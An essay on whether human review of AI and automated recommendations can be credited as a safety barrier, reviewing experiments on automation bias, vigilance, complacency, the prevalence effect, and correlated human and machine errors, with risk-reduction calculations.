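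Written instructions can help people catch some errors. A hospital can tell its nurses to reject any dose above a fixed limit for the patient's weight, and that check is close to an alarm response. But a simple program could apply the same limit without getting tired, so the human check gets credit most easily where a human is least needed. The remaining errors are plausible recommendations that are wrong for reasons nobody foresaw. Finding them is much like diagnosing a novel fault, which gets no credit in LOPA.

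The valve questions are a good test of whether an operator's check is independent of the model. If a pressure sensor reads low and the model recommends opening a valve further, an operator who consults the same sensor will probably agree. An operator who reads a separate gauge has a real chance of catching the error. This resembles the active check in THERP, which has a 0.01 probability of missing an error, but that figure would be too optimistic here. A checker can look up a valve's correct position, whereas the operator may have to judge whether a recommended setting is sensible. The forgotten valve corresponds to a hazard that the model misses, and a confirmation step earns no credit against such a hazard.

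Developers have sometimes avoided relying on the user to catch bad advice. DUST-EXPERT is a conventional program that advises on preventing dust explosions. Clement, Cottam and colleagues describe in *The Development of a Commercial “Shrink-Wrapped Application” to Safety Integrity Level 2* how they treated it as a safety-related system and built the software itself to SIL 2. Developers of an opaque neural network cannot build it to SIL 2 in the same way.

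The invented plant's miss rate of one in ten is the figure the rules allow for a good alarm response. Under a strict reading of the conditions, the plant's engineers could not claim that figure for errors they had not foreseen. If both hazardous recommendations each year were unforeseen errors, the engineers would have to assume two harmful events a year in the safety case instead of one every five years. This is almost certainly too pessimistic, because operators do catch some bad advice, but the alarm rules provide no evidence of how much.

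## How often do people catch a wrong recommendation?

Since the 1990s, experimenters have measured how often people catch wrong recommendations, a question the alarm rules leave open. They choose cases whose right answer they know, give people wrong advice on some of them, and calculate a miss rate from the number of wrong answers people give. To qualify for the customary factor of 10, people would have to reach the right answer in nine out of ten cases where the machine is wrong.

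### Students and pilots in the 1990s

Linda Skitka, Kathleen Mosier and Mark Burdick published the best-known early experiment in 1999. Skitka describes the set-up in *Automation*, a report to NASA. Eighty students flew a simple simulator. They used a joystick to keep a symbol on a moving target, pressed a button when they passed a waypoint on a map, and pressed another when a gauge went into the red. Half of them had a computer aid that announced these events and told them what to do. Of 100 events, the aid failed to announce six and gave a wrong instruction on another six. The students knew that the aid could fail but the gauges and map never did.

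Students with an aid followed its wrong instructions 65 per cent of the time, and nearly a quarter of them followed all six. When the aid failed to announce an event, they missed it 41 per cent of the time. Students without an aid missed the same six events only 3 per cent of the time.

For a safety case, the most useful result is the comparison with the unaided students. Without the aid, the students were a barrier with a risk reduction factor of about 33, and the aid cut this to 2.5. Students with the aid still did better overall, responding correctly to about 89 of the 100 events, against 84 for those without it. A company that measured only average performance would have installed the aid without noticing that it made the students a weaker safety barrier.

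Skitka then tested three remedies on another 144 students. Adding a second crew member made no measurable difference, and neither did putting the word "Verify" on the screen beside each instruction. Students who had learned about commission and omission errors beforehand followed fewer wrong instructions, but still followed 43 per cent of them, and they missed as many unannounced events as everyone else.

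Mosier and her colleagues tested professional pilots, whose results are harder to dismiss than students', on simulated flights from Los Angeles to San Francisco with displays much like those of a Boeing 747-400. The pilots received a false message that an engine was on fire. Aviation Today's *safety in avionics blindly following the computer* (2000) reports that virtually all of them shut the engine down, although they knew of five other indicators they could have checked. In a questionnaire afterwards, the same pilots wrote that such a message alone was not enough to diagnose a fire. One type of event is weak evidence of how often people catch wrong recommendations, but it shows that professionals can know the right rule and still not apply it.

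### Radiologists

In *Automation Bias in Mammography* (Dratsch, Chen and colleagues, 2023), 27 radiologists graded 50 mammograms on BI-RADS, the standard scale for how suspicious a breast image looks. Each image came with a grade that supposedly came from an AI system. The first ten suggested grades were all correct, which gave the radiologists reason to trust the system. Twelve of the next 40 were wrong.

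When the suggestion was right, radiologists at every level of experience graded about 80 per cent of the images correctly. When it was wrong, the least experienced got 20 per cent right, the moderately experienced 25 per cent and the very experienced 45 per cent. Some of these errors would have done little harm, since a slightly wrong grade does not always change the patient's care.

Yan Chen's team at the University of Nottingham had ten people read the same 60 mammograms twice, first without help and then, six weeks later, with a commercial AI tool that marks suspicious areas. The tool missed the cancer in 14 of the cases. According to AuntMinnie's *Incorrect AI suggestions influence reader performance on mammography*, the typical reader found 71 per cent of those cancers alone and only 39 per cent with the tool. Missing a cancer that the tool did not mark is an omission error.

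The team also tracked the readers' eye movements. On the cancers that the tool had missed, readers fixed their gaze 0.44 times a second instead of 0.47, and each fixation was about 4 per cent shorter. These changes are small compared with the fall in detection. The readers probably still looked at most of the image but judged suspicious patches harmless because the tool hadn't marked them.

False alarms from the same tool did not make readers less accurate. On 14 healthy cases that the tool had wrongly marked, readers correctly cleared 39 per cent with the tool and 21 per cent without it. A radiologist can examine and dismiss a mark on the screen, which may be why missing marks did more harm.

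### Doctors and language models

Language models explain their advice in fluent prose, which may make errors harder to spot. *Automation Bias in Large Language Model Assisted Diagnostic Reasoning Among AI-Trained Physicians* describes a randomised trial in Pakistan in the summer of 2025. The 44 doctors had completed a 20-hour course on AI that covered how to evaluate its output critically. They had 75 minutes to diagnose six written cases and could consult recommendations from ChatGPT-4o. For half the doctors, the researchers had put deliberate errors into three of the six recommendations.

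The doctors given sound recommendations chose the right diagnosis 90.5 per cent of the time. Those given the flawed set did so 76.1 per cent of the time, but that average includes the three cases where their advice was sound. If they did as well as the other group on those three, they got about 62 per cent of the flawed cases right and missed about 38 per cent. The miss rate was presumably higher among doctors who read the bad advice, because only about 70 per cent consulted ChatGPT, according to NEJM Clinician.

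Planted errors may not resemble the ones a model makes by itself. *Large language models improve physician accuracy but lead to false reliance* (Chanda, Wies and colleagues, 2026) used a model's own mistakes instead. In the study, 46 dermatology physicians each answered 16 multiple-choice questions alone. They then saw the answers from CORA, a language model that looks up and cites medical literature, and could change their own. Their accuracy rose from 70.8 to 82.6 per cent.

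According to the published counts, CORA was wrong in 92 of the 736 decisions. In 48 of those, the doctor had first given the right answer, and in 17 of the 48 (35 per cent) the doctor dropped it. Chanda and colleagues concentrate on this rate because it measures how strongly the machine's advice sways people away from a correct judgement.

A safety case needs the miss rate across all 92 bad recommendations. In the other 44 decisions, the doctor had been wrong from the start, and none ended with the right answer. This brings the total to 61 wrong decisions, a miss rate of 66 per cent. Most of those misses had little to do with automation bias, because the doctors didn't know the answer either. They were wrong more often on the questions the model got wrong than on the rest, which is a sign of the dependence that a later section discusses.

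Doctors who had the right answer gave it up for CORA's wrong one in 15 of 23 cases when they thought at least one cited source supported CORA, but in only 2 of 25 when they thought none did. Including the doctors who started out wrong, the miss rate was about 83 per cent when a source seemed to support CORA's wrong answer and about 50 per cent when none did. A hospital that tested its staff only on badly supported answers would therefore find that human review reduced errors by a factor of 2, although the factor for more plausible errors is about 1.2.

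There is much less evidence of this kind from process plants, where the factor of 10 comes from. *Managing the unexpected* (2025) describes a simulated control room for a formaldehyde plant with four groups of 23 people, mostly chemical engineering students. One group had an AI decision support system, to measure how far it improved performance, not what operators do when it is wrong. Most of the evidence on that question so far comes from medicine and aviation.

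### The miss rates as risk reduction factors

A miss in the table is any wrong decision that followed wrong or missing advice, whatever the reason. The column before the miss rate shows the error rate of the same or comparable people when they had correct advice or none. Two of the experiments in the table have not come up earlier. In *Pediatric Autism Diagnosis Accuracy and Confidence*, clinicians diagnosed autism with a support system that was sometimes wrong. In *The Influence of Large Language Model-Generated Artificial Intelligence Risk Estimates* (Dusunceli Atman, Bozer Uludag and colleagues, 2026), 20 trainee radiologists received written descriptions of breast images, each with an AI estimate of the cancer risk.

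| Experiment | Cases with wrong or missing advice | Errors with correct advice or none | Miss rate | Risk reduction factor |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Skitka: students, wrong instruction | 6 in 100 | – | 65% | 1.5 |
| Skitka: students, missing announcement | 6 in 100 | 3% (no aid) | 41% | 2.5 |
| Aviation Today: pilots, false fire message | – | – | Nearly 100% | About 1 |
| Dratsch and colleagues: inexperienced radiologists | 12 in 40 | 20% (correct advice) | 80% | 1.2 |
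| Dratsch and colleagues: moderately experienced | 12 in 40 | 19% (correct advice) | 75% | 1.3 |
| Dratsch and colleagues: very experienced | 12 in 40 | 18% (correct advice) | 55% | 1.8 |
| AuntMinnie: mammogram readers, cancers the AI missed | 14 in 60 | 29% (no AI) | 61% | 1.6 |
| *Pediatric Autism Diagnosis Accuracy and Confidence*: clinicians | – | 38% (correct advice) | 60% | 1.7 |
| *Automation Bias in Large Language Model Assisted Diagnostic Reasoning Among AI-Trained Physicians* | 3 in 6 | 10% (correct advice) | About 38% (estimate) | 2.6 |
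| Chanda and colleagues: dermatology physicians | 1 in 8 | 48% (no AI) | 66% | 1.5 |
| Dusunceli Atman and colleagues: early-stage trainees | About half | 23% (correct advice) | 55% | 1.8 |
| Dusunceli Atman and colleagues: advanced trainees | About half | 9% (correct advice) | 11% | 9.4 |

All but one of the factors are below 3. At the invented plant from the first section, reducing the factor from 10 to 1.5 would raise the accident rate from one every five years to about four every three years.

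The advanced trainees are the exception. They made nearly as many errors with good advice as with bad, so the advice had almost no influence on them. When advice has so little influence, people's own error rate limits the factor. The same limit applies to the radiologists in the mammography experiment, who misgraded about one image in five even when the suggestion was correct. If the wrong suggestions had not influenced them at all, they would still have reached a factor of only about 5.

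The experiments are small, so the factors are less exact than they look. The factor of 9.4 is based on eight wrong answers out of 75, and its true value could easily be 6 or 15. A true value of 10 is much less plausible for the other groups.

### Why some experiments find little automation bias

*Survey for Categorising Explainable AI Studies Using Data Analysis Task Frameworks* (2025) lists nine studies that found automation bias and four that did not. The four that did not all tested experts on tasks that resembled their own work. Most of the nine tested paid online workers, who do many small tasks as fast as they can, on problems they had no knowledge of or stake in, such as predicting whether a criminal would reoffend. The survey attributes the bias to these workers having no reason to check the advice properly.

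This explanation is plausible for the online workers, but it cannot account for all the results, because Dratsch's radiologists and the Nottingham readers were doing something close to their daily work and wrong advice still misled them badly.

The visibility of the error seems to matter at least as much. The trainees in Dusunceli Atman's experiment read a text that spelled out the findings, and the wrong risk estimates were typically off by about 40 percentage points. An advanced trainee who read a description of an obvious cancer next to a low risk estimate could see that something was wrong. On a five-point confidence scale, the typical advanced trainee gave the wrong estimates the lowest score, whereas the typical early-stage trainee gave them a 3. Chanda's physicians likewise kept nearly all their correct first answers when CORA gave a wrong answer that its citations did not seem to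 support. With an actual mammogram, the evidence that the machine is wrong is a faint pattern that the radiologist may miss.

But people can miss a wrong recommendation even when they have good evidence against it. The students in the 1999 experiment followed the aid even though infallible gauges on the same screen contradicted it.

Experience usually helps people catch wrong recommendations, but how much it helps varies between experiments. *Automation bias in AI-assisted detection of cerebral aneurysms on time-of-flight MR angiography* describes a small experiment in which nine readers examined brain scans. On some scans, an AI had marked an aneurysm, a bulge in an artery, where there was none. Inexperienced readers called 63 per cent of these scans unremarkable when they read them alone, but only 23 per cent when they saw the false mark. Very experienced readers called 63 per cent unremarkable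 in both cases. In the mammography experiment, by contrast, even very experienced radiologists misread more than half of the cases in which the advice was wrong.

Training for a particular kind of decision may also help. In *What is Human in Judgment?*, Kahn, Horowitz and Samotin (2026) had 236 cadets at the US military academy at West Point identify a target, receive advice from an algorithm or a human analyst, and reconsider. The cadets were less prone to automation bias than members of the public of similar age and education. Kahn and colleagues suspect that the academy's training is the reason but acknowledge that they cannot prove it. The cadets were also volunteers answering a 12-minute survey, in conditions unlike those of a command post.

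Workload, which is often blamed for automation bias, cannot by itself explain the errors in the 1999 experiment, because the unaided students had the same joystick to handle and missed almost nothing. More likely, busy people look for something to hand over, and an aid lets them do it. The effort of correcting an error also matters. The *International AI Safety Report* (Bengio, Clare and colleagues, 2026) cites an experiment in which 2,784 people were less likely to correct the AI's mistakes when doing so took more work.

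Bengio and colleagues also list accountability among the factors that affect how much people rely on a machine. A finding from Skitka's study may help explain why. Students who felt that the aid had taken over responsibility for watching the gauges made more errors of both kinds. This is only a correlation, and students who made more errors may have said afterwards that the job was the computer's to excuse their mistakes. Nobody has yet quantified accountability in a way that engineers could use in a calculation, and signing a form may not have the same effect as feeling accountable.

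### Why a laboratory rate is not a field rate

A safety case cannot use a factor from the table directly, because workplaces differ from laboratories in ways that both raise and lower the miss rate.

Some differences between experiments and real work suggest that people catch more errors at work. A volunteer assessing an invented patient has less reason to be careful, because a mistake harms nobody. A doctor in a hospital can examine the patient again, order another test or ask a colleague, and a wrong diagnosis may come to light when the treatment fails. *Real-Time Artificial Intelligence Diagnostic Copilot in Simulated Primary Care Consultations* notes that most randomised trials of language models with doctors have used fixed written cases or structured tasks, which lack the back-and-forth of a consultation. Experimenters may also pick unusually hard cases. In the Nottingham experiment,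 the AI was wrong on 28 of 60 mammograms, and readers working without it wrongly flagged most of the healthy images it had marked.

However, the rarity of errors probably makes a real operator less likely to catch one. Participants in these experiments met a machine error somewhere between once in two cases and once in eight or so, often enough to keep them suspicious. The operator at the invented plant meets a hazardous error once in 10,000 cases, and the next section covers how that affects attention. Participants also used the system for only an hour or two, whereas an operator may spend years watching it be right.

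The task is also different. Nearly all the participants had to work out their own answer with the machine's advice beside them, whereas someone who only has to confirm a recommendation can approve or reject it without forming a view of the case. Chanda's physicians had even committed to an answer before they saw the model's. Few workplaces require that, so the 35 per cent rate at which they abandoned correct answers may well be lower than the rate in practice.

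*Augmentation or erosion?*, a review of AI in clinical reasoning, cautions that the mammography experiment used a sham AI. Dratsch and colleagues therefore measured how radiologists respond to advice they believe comes from a machine, which is not quite the same as how they respond to a product they have learned to use.

Evidence from real workplaces is scarce. *An LLM chatbot to facilitate primary-to-specialist care transitions* describes a trial with real patients that compared the notes of doctors who had a chatbot's assessment with the notes of doctors who had none. A classifier could barely tell them apart, which the researchers took as evidence that doctors were not copying the chatbot. This is reassuring about wholesale copying, but the comparison did not single out the cases in which the chatbot was wrong. A doctor could accept a rare dangerous error without their notes as a whole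 looking any different.

For all these reasons, people using a given system in the field could catch wrong recommendations more or less often than anyone in the table. But almost no group of participants in the experiments reduced plausible machine errors by a factor of 10, so an engineer who claims that factor for a human check needs evidence from that particular system.

### Rejecting good advice

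People also overrule machines that are right. In 1988 the American warship USS Vincennes shot down Iran Air Flight 655. According to Kahn and colleagues, the ship's combat system had correctly identified the aircraft as a civilian airliner, but the crew, under extreme stress, rejected this and relied on their own mistaken judgement. The same people can make both errors. *Agentic AI Enhances Physician Trust in Clinical Decision Making* (2026) found that physicians consistently trusted some incorrect outputs and distrusted some correct ones.

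In Chanda's experiment, doctors added more errors by rejecting correct recommendations than they removed by catching wrong ones. CORA alone would have been wrong in 92 of 736 decisions. The doctors corrected 31 of those errors but gave a wrong answer in 67 decisions where CORA was right, mostly because they stuck to a mistaken first answer. This left 128 errors, more than CORA would have made without the doctors' check.

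This comparison makes the model look somewhat better than it is. The questions came from public benchmarks, which CORA's underlying model may have seen in training, and they had clear multiple-choice answers. Other trials found similar results, though. In *Large Language Model Influence on Diagnostic Reasoning* (Goh, Gallo and colleagues, 2024), 50 doctors worked through written cases with or without GPT-4. The median score was 76 per cent with the model and 74 per cent without, a difference that could be due to chance. The model alone scored 16 percentage points higher than the doctors without it, according to *Perspectives on the Limits and Clinical Alignment of Medical AI*. *AI Consilium* (2026) cites a newer randomised trial in which doctors did improve with AI, whether they consulted it before or after forming their own opinion, but still did not clearly beat the AI alone.

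*When combinations of humans and AI are useful* (Vaccaro, Almaatouq and Malone, 2024) is a meta-analysis of 106 experiments from 2020 to mid-2023. On average, people working with AI did worse than the better of the person or the AI alone, by a modest quarter of a standard deviation or so. Combinations tended to beat the better of the two when that was the person, and to do worse when it was the AI. They also did worse on tasks that involved making a decision, such as whether to accept a recommendation, and did better on tasks that involved creating something.

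A human check can be worth keeping even when the model scores higher on average accuracy, because that average gives every error the same weight. The check may be worthwhile if it catches the few errors that kill people, even if it adds many harmless ones. An engineer has to know which errors the person catches and what consequences the needless rejections have.

Where standing still is safe, a needless rejection costs little more than time. Elsewhere the basic sum from the first section needs another term:

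harm from rejections per year = correct recommendations per year × share wrongly rejected × chance that a rejection does harm

Suppose the plant's operator wrongly rejects 1 per cent of the 20,000 recommendations, and one such rejection in 1,000 leads to an accident. These rejections would cause 0.2 accidents a year, as many as missed errors would cause if the operator did reduce the risk from wrong recommendations by a factor of 10.

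## What happens to attention when errors are rare?

The people in the experiments on wrong advice saw errors often, but someone who checks a good model at work may rarely see a dangerous one. Suppose a hospital pharmacist checks 50 recommended doses a day, 220 days a year, and one dose in 10,000 is dangerously wrong. The pharmacist would make 11,000 checks a year and see a dangerous error about once every eleven months.

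"Losing vigilance" can refer to three separate effects in a person checking a machine that rarely errs. The vigilance decrement is the tendency to detect fewer rare signals the longer a person keeps watch. Complacency is reduced monitoring of a machine that has been reliable. The prevalence effect is a higher miss rate for things that seldom appear. These effects need different remedies. A rest break can undo the vigilance decrement, but it doesn't make errors more common, so a well-rested pharmacist could still miss a dosing error that appears once a year.

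### The vigilance decrement

In the Second World War, British airborne radar operators missed more German submarines the longer they watched their screens. The Royal Air Force asked Norman Mackworth to study the problem. Shalev's *Mackworth’s clock is still ticking* describes Mackworth's laboratory test. People watched a pointer move round a blank circle, one step a second, and reported when it skipped a step, which happened 12 times in 20 minutes. *Vigilance and Target Detection*, a review chapter about tank crews and similar teams, reports that accuracy fell by about 10 per cent in the first half-hour and then more slowly over the rest of a two-hour session. A half-hour break restored it fully.

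Klein and Feltmate (2025), in *The vigilance decrement*, review 75 years of attempts to explain why detection declines during a watch and conclude that no single explanation is enough. Mental resources may run down, or the mind may wander. Another explanation is that people begin a watch expecting too many signals and report fewer as they learn the true rate. An analysis of 30 published studies supported this explanation, but it can't fully account for the decline. Mackworth's subjects recovered after a break, which would not have made them forget how rare the signals were.

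The decrement is probably the least of the three worries for a person who confirms recommendations. The pointer's skip was over in a second, whereas a recommended dose stays on the screen until the pharmacist deals with it. *Use-inspired basic research in medical image perception* makes the same distinction between the fleeting signals of vigilance experiments and medical images, which stay up until the reader moves on. According to Klein and Feltmate, the psychologist Donald Broadbent concluded in 1971 that detection does not decline over a watch when the signals persist.

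The decline is sometimes small even when signals are fleeting. *Vigilance and Target Detection* describes experiments in which people monitored between 6 and 36 sources for several hours, and their performance declined little or not at all, although they missed many signals throughout. In another experiment, the decline disappeared once people had practised until detection became automatic. These were laboratory tasks too, but a display with dozens of sources is closer to a control room than a single pointer is. Still, complexity does not reliably prevent the decline. In a third experiment, people watched three displays at once, and their performance began to decline from the first signal.

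An operator in the override arrangement is much closer to Mackworth's subjects than the pharmacist is.

### Complacency

Parasuraman, Molloy and Singh (1993), in *Performance consequences of automation-induced 'complacency'*, had 40 people fly a simulator for four half-hour sessions. The participants tracked a target and managed fuel by hand while an automatic system monitored for malfunctions, and they were supposed to catch the ones it missed. The share of malfunctions the system caught stayed constant for some participants, at either a high or a low level, and switched between low and high every ten minutes for the others.

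After about 20 minutes, people using automation with constant reliability caught substantially fewer of its failures than people using automation whose reliability varied. Some of the constant systems were consistently poor, so complacency seems to come from steady performance as well as from good performance. People apparently decide how closely to watch a machine, then stop revising that decision when its behaviour stops changing.

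When monitoring was the only task, people caught the failures very efficiently, and the system's reliability made no difference. Complacency in this experiment therefore depended on how busy people divided their attention. This is encouraging for sites that can afford a dedicated checker, but few can, since companies often install an advisory model to free people for other work. The pharmacist will also have to answer the telephone and serve a queue of customers.

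Two hours in a simulator are also weak evidence of how closely people watch a machine after a year without a serious mistake. Parasuraman and colleagues needed frequent failures to measure monitoring.

### The prevalence effect

The prevalence effect, in which people miss more targets when targets are rare, occurs even without long watches or a machine. Jeremy Wolfe and his colleagues asked people to search images for a target and varied how often one was there. When the share of images with a target fell from 50 to 1 per cent, the miss rate rose from 7 to 30 per cent, according to *Intrinsic motivation and false feedback reduce the low prevalence effect*.

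Evans, Birdwell and Wolfe (2013), in *If You Don't Find It Often, You Often Don't Find It*, found that radiologists missed more cancers when cancer was rare. Over nine months, the researchers slipped 100 mammograms, half of them showing cancer, into the normal screening work of 14 radiologists at a working hospital. Cancer remained rare, rising only from about 0.3 to 1 per cent of patients, and nobody reported recognising a planted case. The radiologists missed 30 per cent of the planted cancers. When six of them later read all 100 cases together in a laboratory session, they missed 12 per cent. Seven of the 15 cancers missed in the clinic were found by all six.

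As a barrier against missed cancers, these radiologists had a risk reduction factor of about 8 in the laboratory and 3.3 in the clinic. Besides the difference in prevalence, the radiologists knew that the laboratory session was an experiment. But one would expect people to try harder with real patients, which would have raised the clinic figure.

Scientific American's *Baggage Screeners Detect Danger Better with More Danger to Detect* describes a similar experiment with airport screeners. The screeners looked at five sets of X-rayed bags, and weapons were rare in all but the fourth. They did better on the fourth set, and the improvement carried over to the fifth, where weapons were rare again. This result is one argument for planting test errors.

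All these targets were far more common than the pharmacist's bad dose. The closest data come from *The ultra-rare-item effect*, in which Mitroff and Biggs studied millions of searches in a baggage-screening game. According to the Association for Psychological Science's *Super Rare Items Are Most Likely to Be Missed*, players found 92 per cent of the illegal items that appeared more than 1 per cent of the time, but only 27 per cent of those that appeared less than 0.15 per cent of the time. These rates give risk reduction factors of 12.5 and 1.4. Players have less at stake than a pharmacist, and the rarest items may also have been the least familiar. But even these "ultra-rare" items could be nearly 15 times as common as one in 10,000.

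### Why a sensible person stops objecting

Signal detection theory distinguishes two reasons a person might miss an error. The person may have low sensitivity, meaning they are poor at telling wrong recommendations from correct ones. Or they may tell them apart fairly well but have a high threshold, meaning they demand strong evidence before objecting.

In a simple model, every recommendation arouses some suspicion. Wrong ones arouse more on average, but the two groups overlap. Sensitivity is the distance between the two averages, measured in standard deviations (the usual measure of spread). If the pharmacist's sensitivity is 2, suspicion follows a bell curve in both groups, and the threshold for querying a dose is halfway between the averages, the pharmacist misses 16 per cent of the wrong doses and queries 16 per cent of the correct ones. That is about 1,750 needless queries a year, or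 eight every working day, to catch one error. Raising the threshold by one standard deviation cuts the needless queries to about 250 a year but increases the miss rate to 50 per cent.

How high should the threshold be? An objection is worth making when

chance that the recommendation is wrong × harm from accepting it > chance that it is right × cost of a needless objection

Suppose a missed error does 1,000 times as much harm as a needless query. If one in 10,000 of the model's doses is wrong, the pharmacist should query a dose only when the warning signs are at least ten times as likely with a wrong dose as with a correct one. If the model improves to one error in 100,000, that threshold rises to 100 times. Even an alert, diligent pharmacist would therefore query less as the model improves, to make good use of colleagues' time.

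*The role of feedback in the low-prevalence effect* (Caruso, Fox and colleagues, 2026) tested this account by pooling 62 comparisons from 29 publications. When targets became rare, people's thresholds rose by an average of 1.8 standard deviations, a very large shift for a psychology experiment. Their sensitivity did not reliably change, and the shift was no smaller in radiologists and security officers than in novices. The average is probably somewhat too high, because smaller studies tended to report larger shifts, and more than half of the eligible comparisons lacked usable data. Few of the studies tested a prevalence below 1 per cent.

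The change in threshold may not explain the whole hospital result. On the same bell-curve assumptions, that change alone would have cut false alarms from 27 per cent in the laboratory to about 10 per cent in the clinic, but they fell only to 20 per cent. With 50 healthy cases, the gap could be partly chance, or the radiologists may also have searched less thoroughly.

Explanations of the vigilance decrement have moved in the same direction. Researchers long argued over whether sensitivity falls during a watch. People in vigilance experiments raise so few false alarms that the false alarm rate can hardly drop further, so a higher threshold for reporting a signal can look like lost sensitivity. *Understanding vigilance and its decrement* (Hemmerich, Luna and colleagues, 2025) cites recent analyses that supported only a rising threshold and lapses of attention as causes. Klein and Feltmate think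 it would be wrong to rule out a loss of sensitivity for all tasks.

Feedback makes the prevalence effect worse. Caruso and colleagues found that thresholds rose by nearly one standard deviation more when people learned after every case whether they had been right. When targets are rare, this feedback usually confirms that there was nothing there. When people compared unfamiliar faces, a task more like checking a recommendation than searching a picture is, the effect appeared only with feedback. Without feedback, people in some classification tasks have instead begun to count harmless cases as targets.

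This complicates the alarm rules' requirement for feedback. A plant operator who approves a valve setting and sees the pressure stay normal learns once again that approving is safe. A radiologist who hears nothing about outcomes for months gets less of this reassurance, but also has fewer chances to learn from a miss.

### Clinical alerts and partly automated cars

Prescribing software interrupts doctors with warnings about doses and drug interactions, many of which do not matter for the patient. The doctor's threshold here is for taking a warning seriously. If one warning in 50 matters, a doctor who dismisses every one without reading it will be right 98 per cent of the time. Patients are harmed when the doctor dismisses a warning that matters, and making the software more cautious can add to that harm. If the hospital doubles the number of warnings and the new ones are all trivial, only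 one in 100 will matter, and the doctor will have even less reason to read any of them.

Drivers who supervise a car that steers and brakes by itself are exposed to all three effects. They watch for a long time, the system behaves steadily, and it seldom fails. The car keeps driving if they look away. A hazard may also last only a second or two, so the reassuring evidence about signals that stay on the screen does not apply to these drivers.

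*Reducing the low-prevalence effect with probe trials* reports that drivers are less likely to notice road hazards when hazards are rare. But in one of the road-hazard experiments that Caruso and colleagues review, this happened only when people got feedback on their answers. That experiment tested spotting hazards rather than supervising automation, but a supervising driver also gets a kind of feedback, since every uneventful mile suggests that there was no need to intervene. In the complacency experiment, people monitored well when they had nothing else to do, but a driver who no longer has to steer may start doing something else, such as reading messages.

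### When a better machine brings less safety than expected

A better machine leaves fewer errors for the person to catch, but if the person's miss rate also rises, total risk falls by less than the machine's error rate does. The table shows this for a checker who has a sensitivity of 2 and sets the threshold perfectly, where a missed error is 1,000 times as bad as a needless objection. All numbers are per million recommendations.

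| Wrong recommendations | Miss rate | Wrong recommendations let through | Needless objections |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10,000 | 1.6% | 155 | 556,000 |
| 3,000 | 6% | 181 | 326,000 |
| 1,000 | 16% | 159 | 159,000 |
| 100 | 56% | 56 | 15,700 |
| 10 | 90% | 9 | 480 |

Reducing the model's errors from 10,000 to 1,000 does not reduce the number that get past the checker, and that number rises in between. The company saves time because the checker objects far less often, but it gains no safety. Below 1,000 errors, the number let through falls, but by less than a factor of ten for each tenfold improvement. The exact figures depend on the assumptions. A real checker may not know the model's error rate, and the calculation leaves out complacency and lapses of attention, which could make the later rows worse.

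The experiments suggest that the number of misses can rise as targets become rarer, but that this is not typical. In the mammography experiment, cancers were 50 times as rare in the clinic as in the laboratory and the miss rate was only 2.5 times as high, so far fewer cancers were missed per thousand images. The baggage game is less reassuring. If an item went from 1 per cent of bags to 0.15 per cent, and the players' two detection rates held at exactly those frequencies, the number missed would rise from 80 to about 110 per 100,000 bags. However, the published rates cover wide bands of frequency, so the true number could rise or fall.

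A person can at worst miss every error, so improving the machine by more than the person's original risk reduction factor must reduce the harm, if the number of recommendations and the severity of the errors stay the same. At the invented plant, the operator starts with a factor of 10 and the plant has an accident every five years. Suppose a new model makes a quarter as many hazardous errors, one every two years, and the operator's miss rate rises from 10 to 50 per cent. The plant then has an accident every four years instead of every five. With a model 20 times better than the original, the plant would have one accident every ten years even if the operator missed every error.

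Checks with a factor of 1.5 or 2, like most of those in the previous section, can't become much less effective, so almost any substantial improvement to the machine will reduce the harm. A good check can become much less effective when the model gets even moderately better. A company that updates its model therefore cannot reuse the old miss rate in the new safety case, even if the same people do the checking on the same screen.

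## Are the person's errors independent of the machine's?

A company can estimate how often its model and its staff will both err by multiplying their separate error rates, but only if the staff do no worse than usual on the cases the model gets wrong. If a tool and a radiologist each miss one cancer in four, and their errors are independent, both will miss about one cancer in 16. But a faint tumour is hard for both to see, so the radiologist is more likely to miss the cancers that the tool misses. This dependence can remove most of the risk reduction expected from a human check, even if the person is alert and unbiased.

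### The product and the covariance

*Human-machine diversity in the use of computerised advisory systems* (Strigini, Povyakalo and Alberdi, 2003) models breast cancer screening mathematically. A computer tool marks suspicious areas on an X-ray, and a human reader decides whether to recall the patient for more tests. The equations cover patients who have cancer, so the tool fails when it does not mark the cancer, and the reader fails when they do not recall the patient.

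Their first model assumes that readers follow the intended procedure. The reader searches the X-ray alone, then looks at the tool's marks and examines each marked area as carefully as the areas they noticed themselves. The cancer goes unnoticed only if the tool and the reader both overlook it. (The reader can also notice a cancer and wrongly judge it harmless, which the marks are not meant to prevent.)

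Suppose the tool overlooks a particular cancer with probability *m* and the reader overlooks it with probability *h*. They search separately, so the chance that both overlook this cancer is *m* × *h*. For a cancer picked at random, the chance is the average of *m* × *h* over all cancers. The average of a product equals the product of the averages plus the covariance:

P(both miss) = P(machine misses) × P(person misses) + covariance of *m* and *h*

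The covariance is positive if cases that are harder than average for the machine also tend to be harder than average for the person, and zero if there is no such link. It is negative if each is strong where the other is weak, and the pair then does better than the simple product suggests. A tool with a mediocre average score could therefore be more useful than one with a higher score, if it finds the cancers that people overlook.

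In *Use of computer-aided detection (CAD) tools in screening mammography*, Alberdi, Povyakalo and colleagues (2005) reanalysed a British trial in which 50 readers examined the mammograms of 180 patients twice, once with a tool called R2 ImageChecker and once without. Sixty of the patients had cancer, and the tool failed to mark the cancer in a quarter of them. Without the tool, readers failed to recall 24.7 per cent of the patients with cancer. If the failures had been independent, the tool and the reader would both have failed on 6.2 per cent of the cancers (the product of the two failure rates). They both failed on 14.3 per cent, so the covariance of their failures, about 0.081, was larger than that product.

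Across all the cancers, these readers had a risk reduction factor of 4. On the cancers the tool missed, they failed 57.1 per cent of the time, a factor of 1.75. Automation bias cannot explain the difference, because the readers had not seen the tool's marks when they made these decisions.

Something similar happened in the experiment with dermatology physicians and a language model, a far newer machine. Before they saw the model's answers, the doctors were wrong on 48 per cent of the questions that the model got wrong, but on only about 27 per cent of the others.

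### When the person sees the machine's output

Strigini and colleagues doubted that readers would keep to the intended procedure. Nothing stops a busy reader from looking at the marks first, and noticing an area and judging it may not be separate steps in the reader's mind. Their second model therefore makes no assumption about how the tool affects the reader:

P(Hf) = P(Hf|Ms) × P(Ms) + P(Hf|Mf) × P(Mf)

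Hf means that the human fails, Ms that the machine succeeds and Mf that the machine fails. The vertical bar means "given that". In the British trial, readers using the tool failed on 12.4 per cent of the cancers it had marked correctly and 59.4 per cent of those it had not marked correctly. The formula gives 0.124 × 0.75 + 0.594 × 0.25, or about 0.242.

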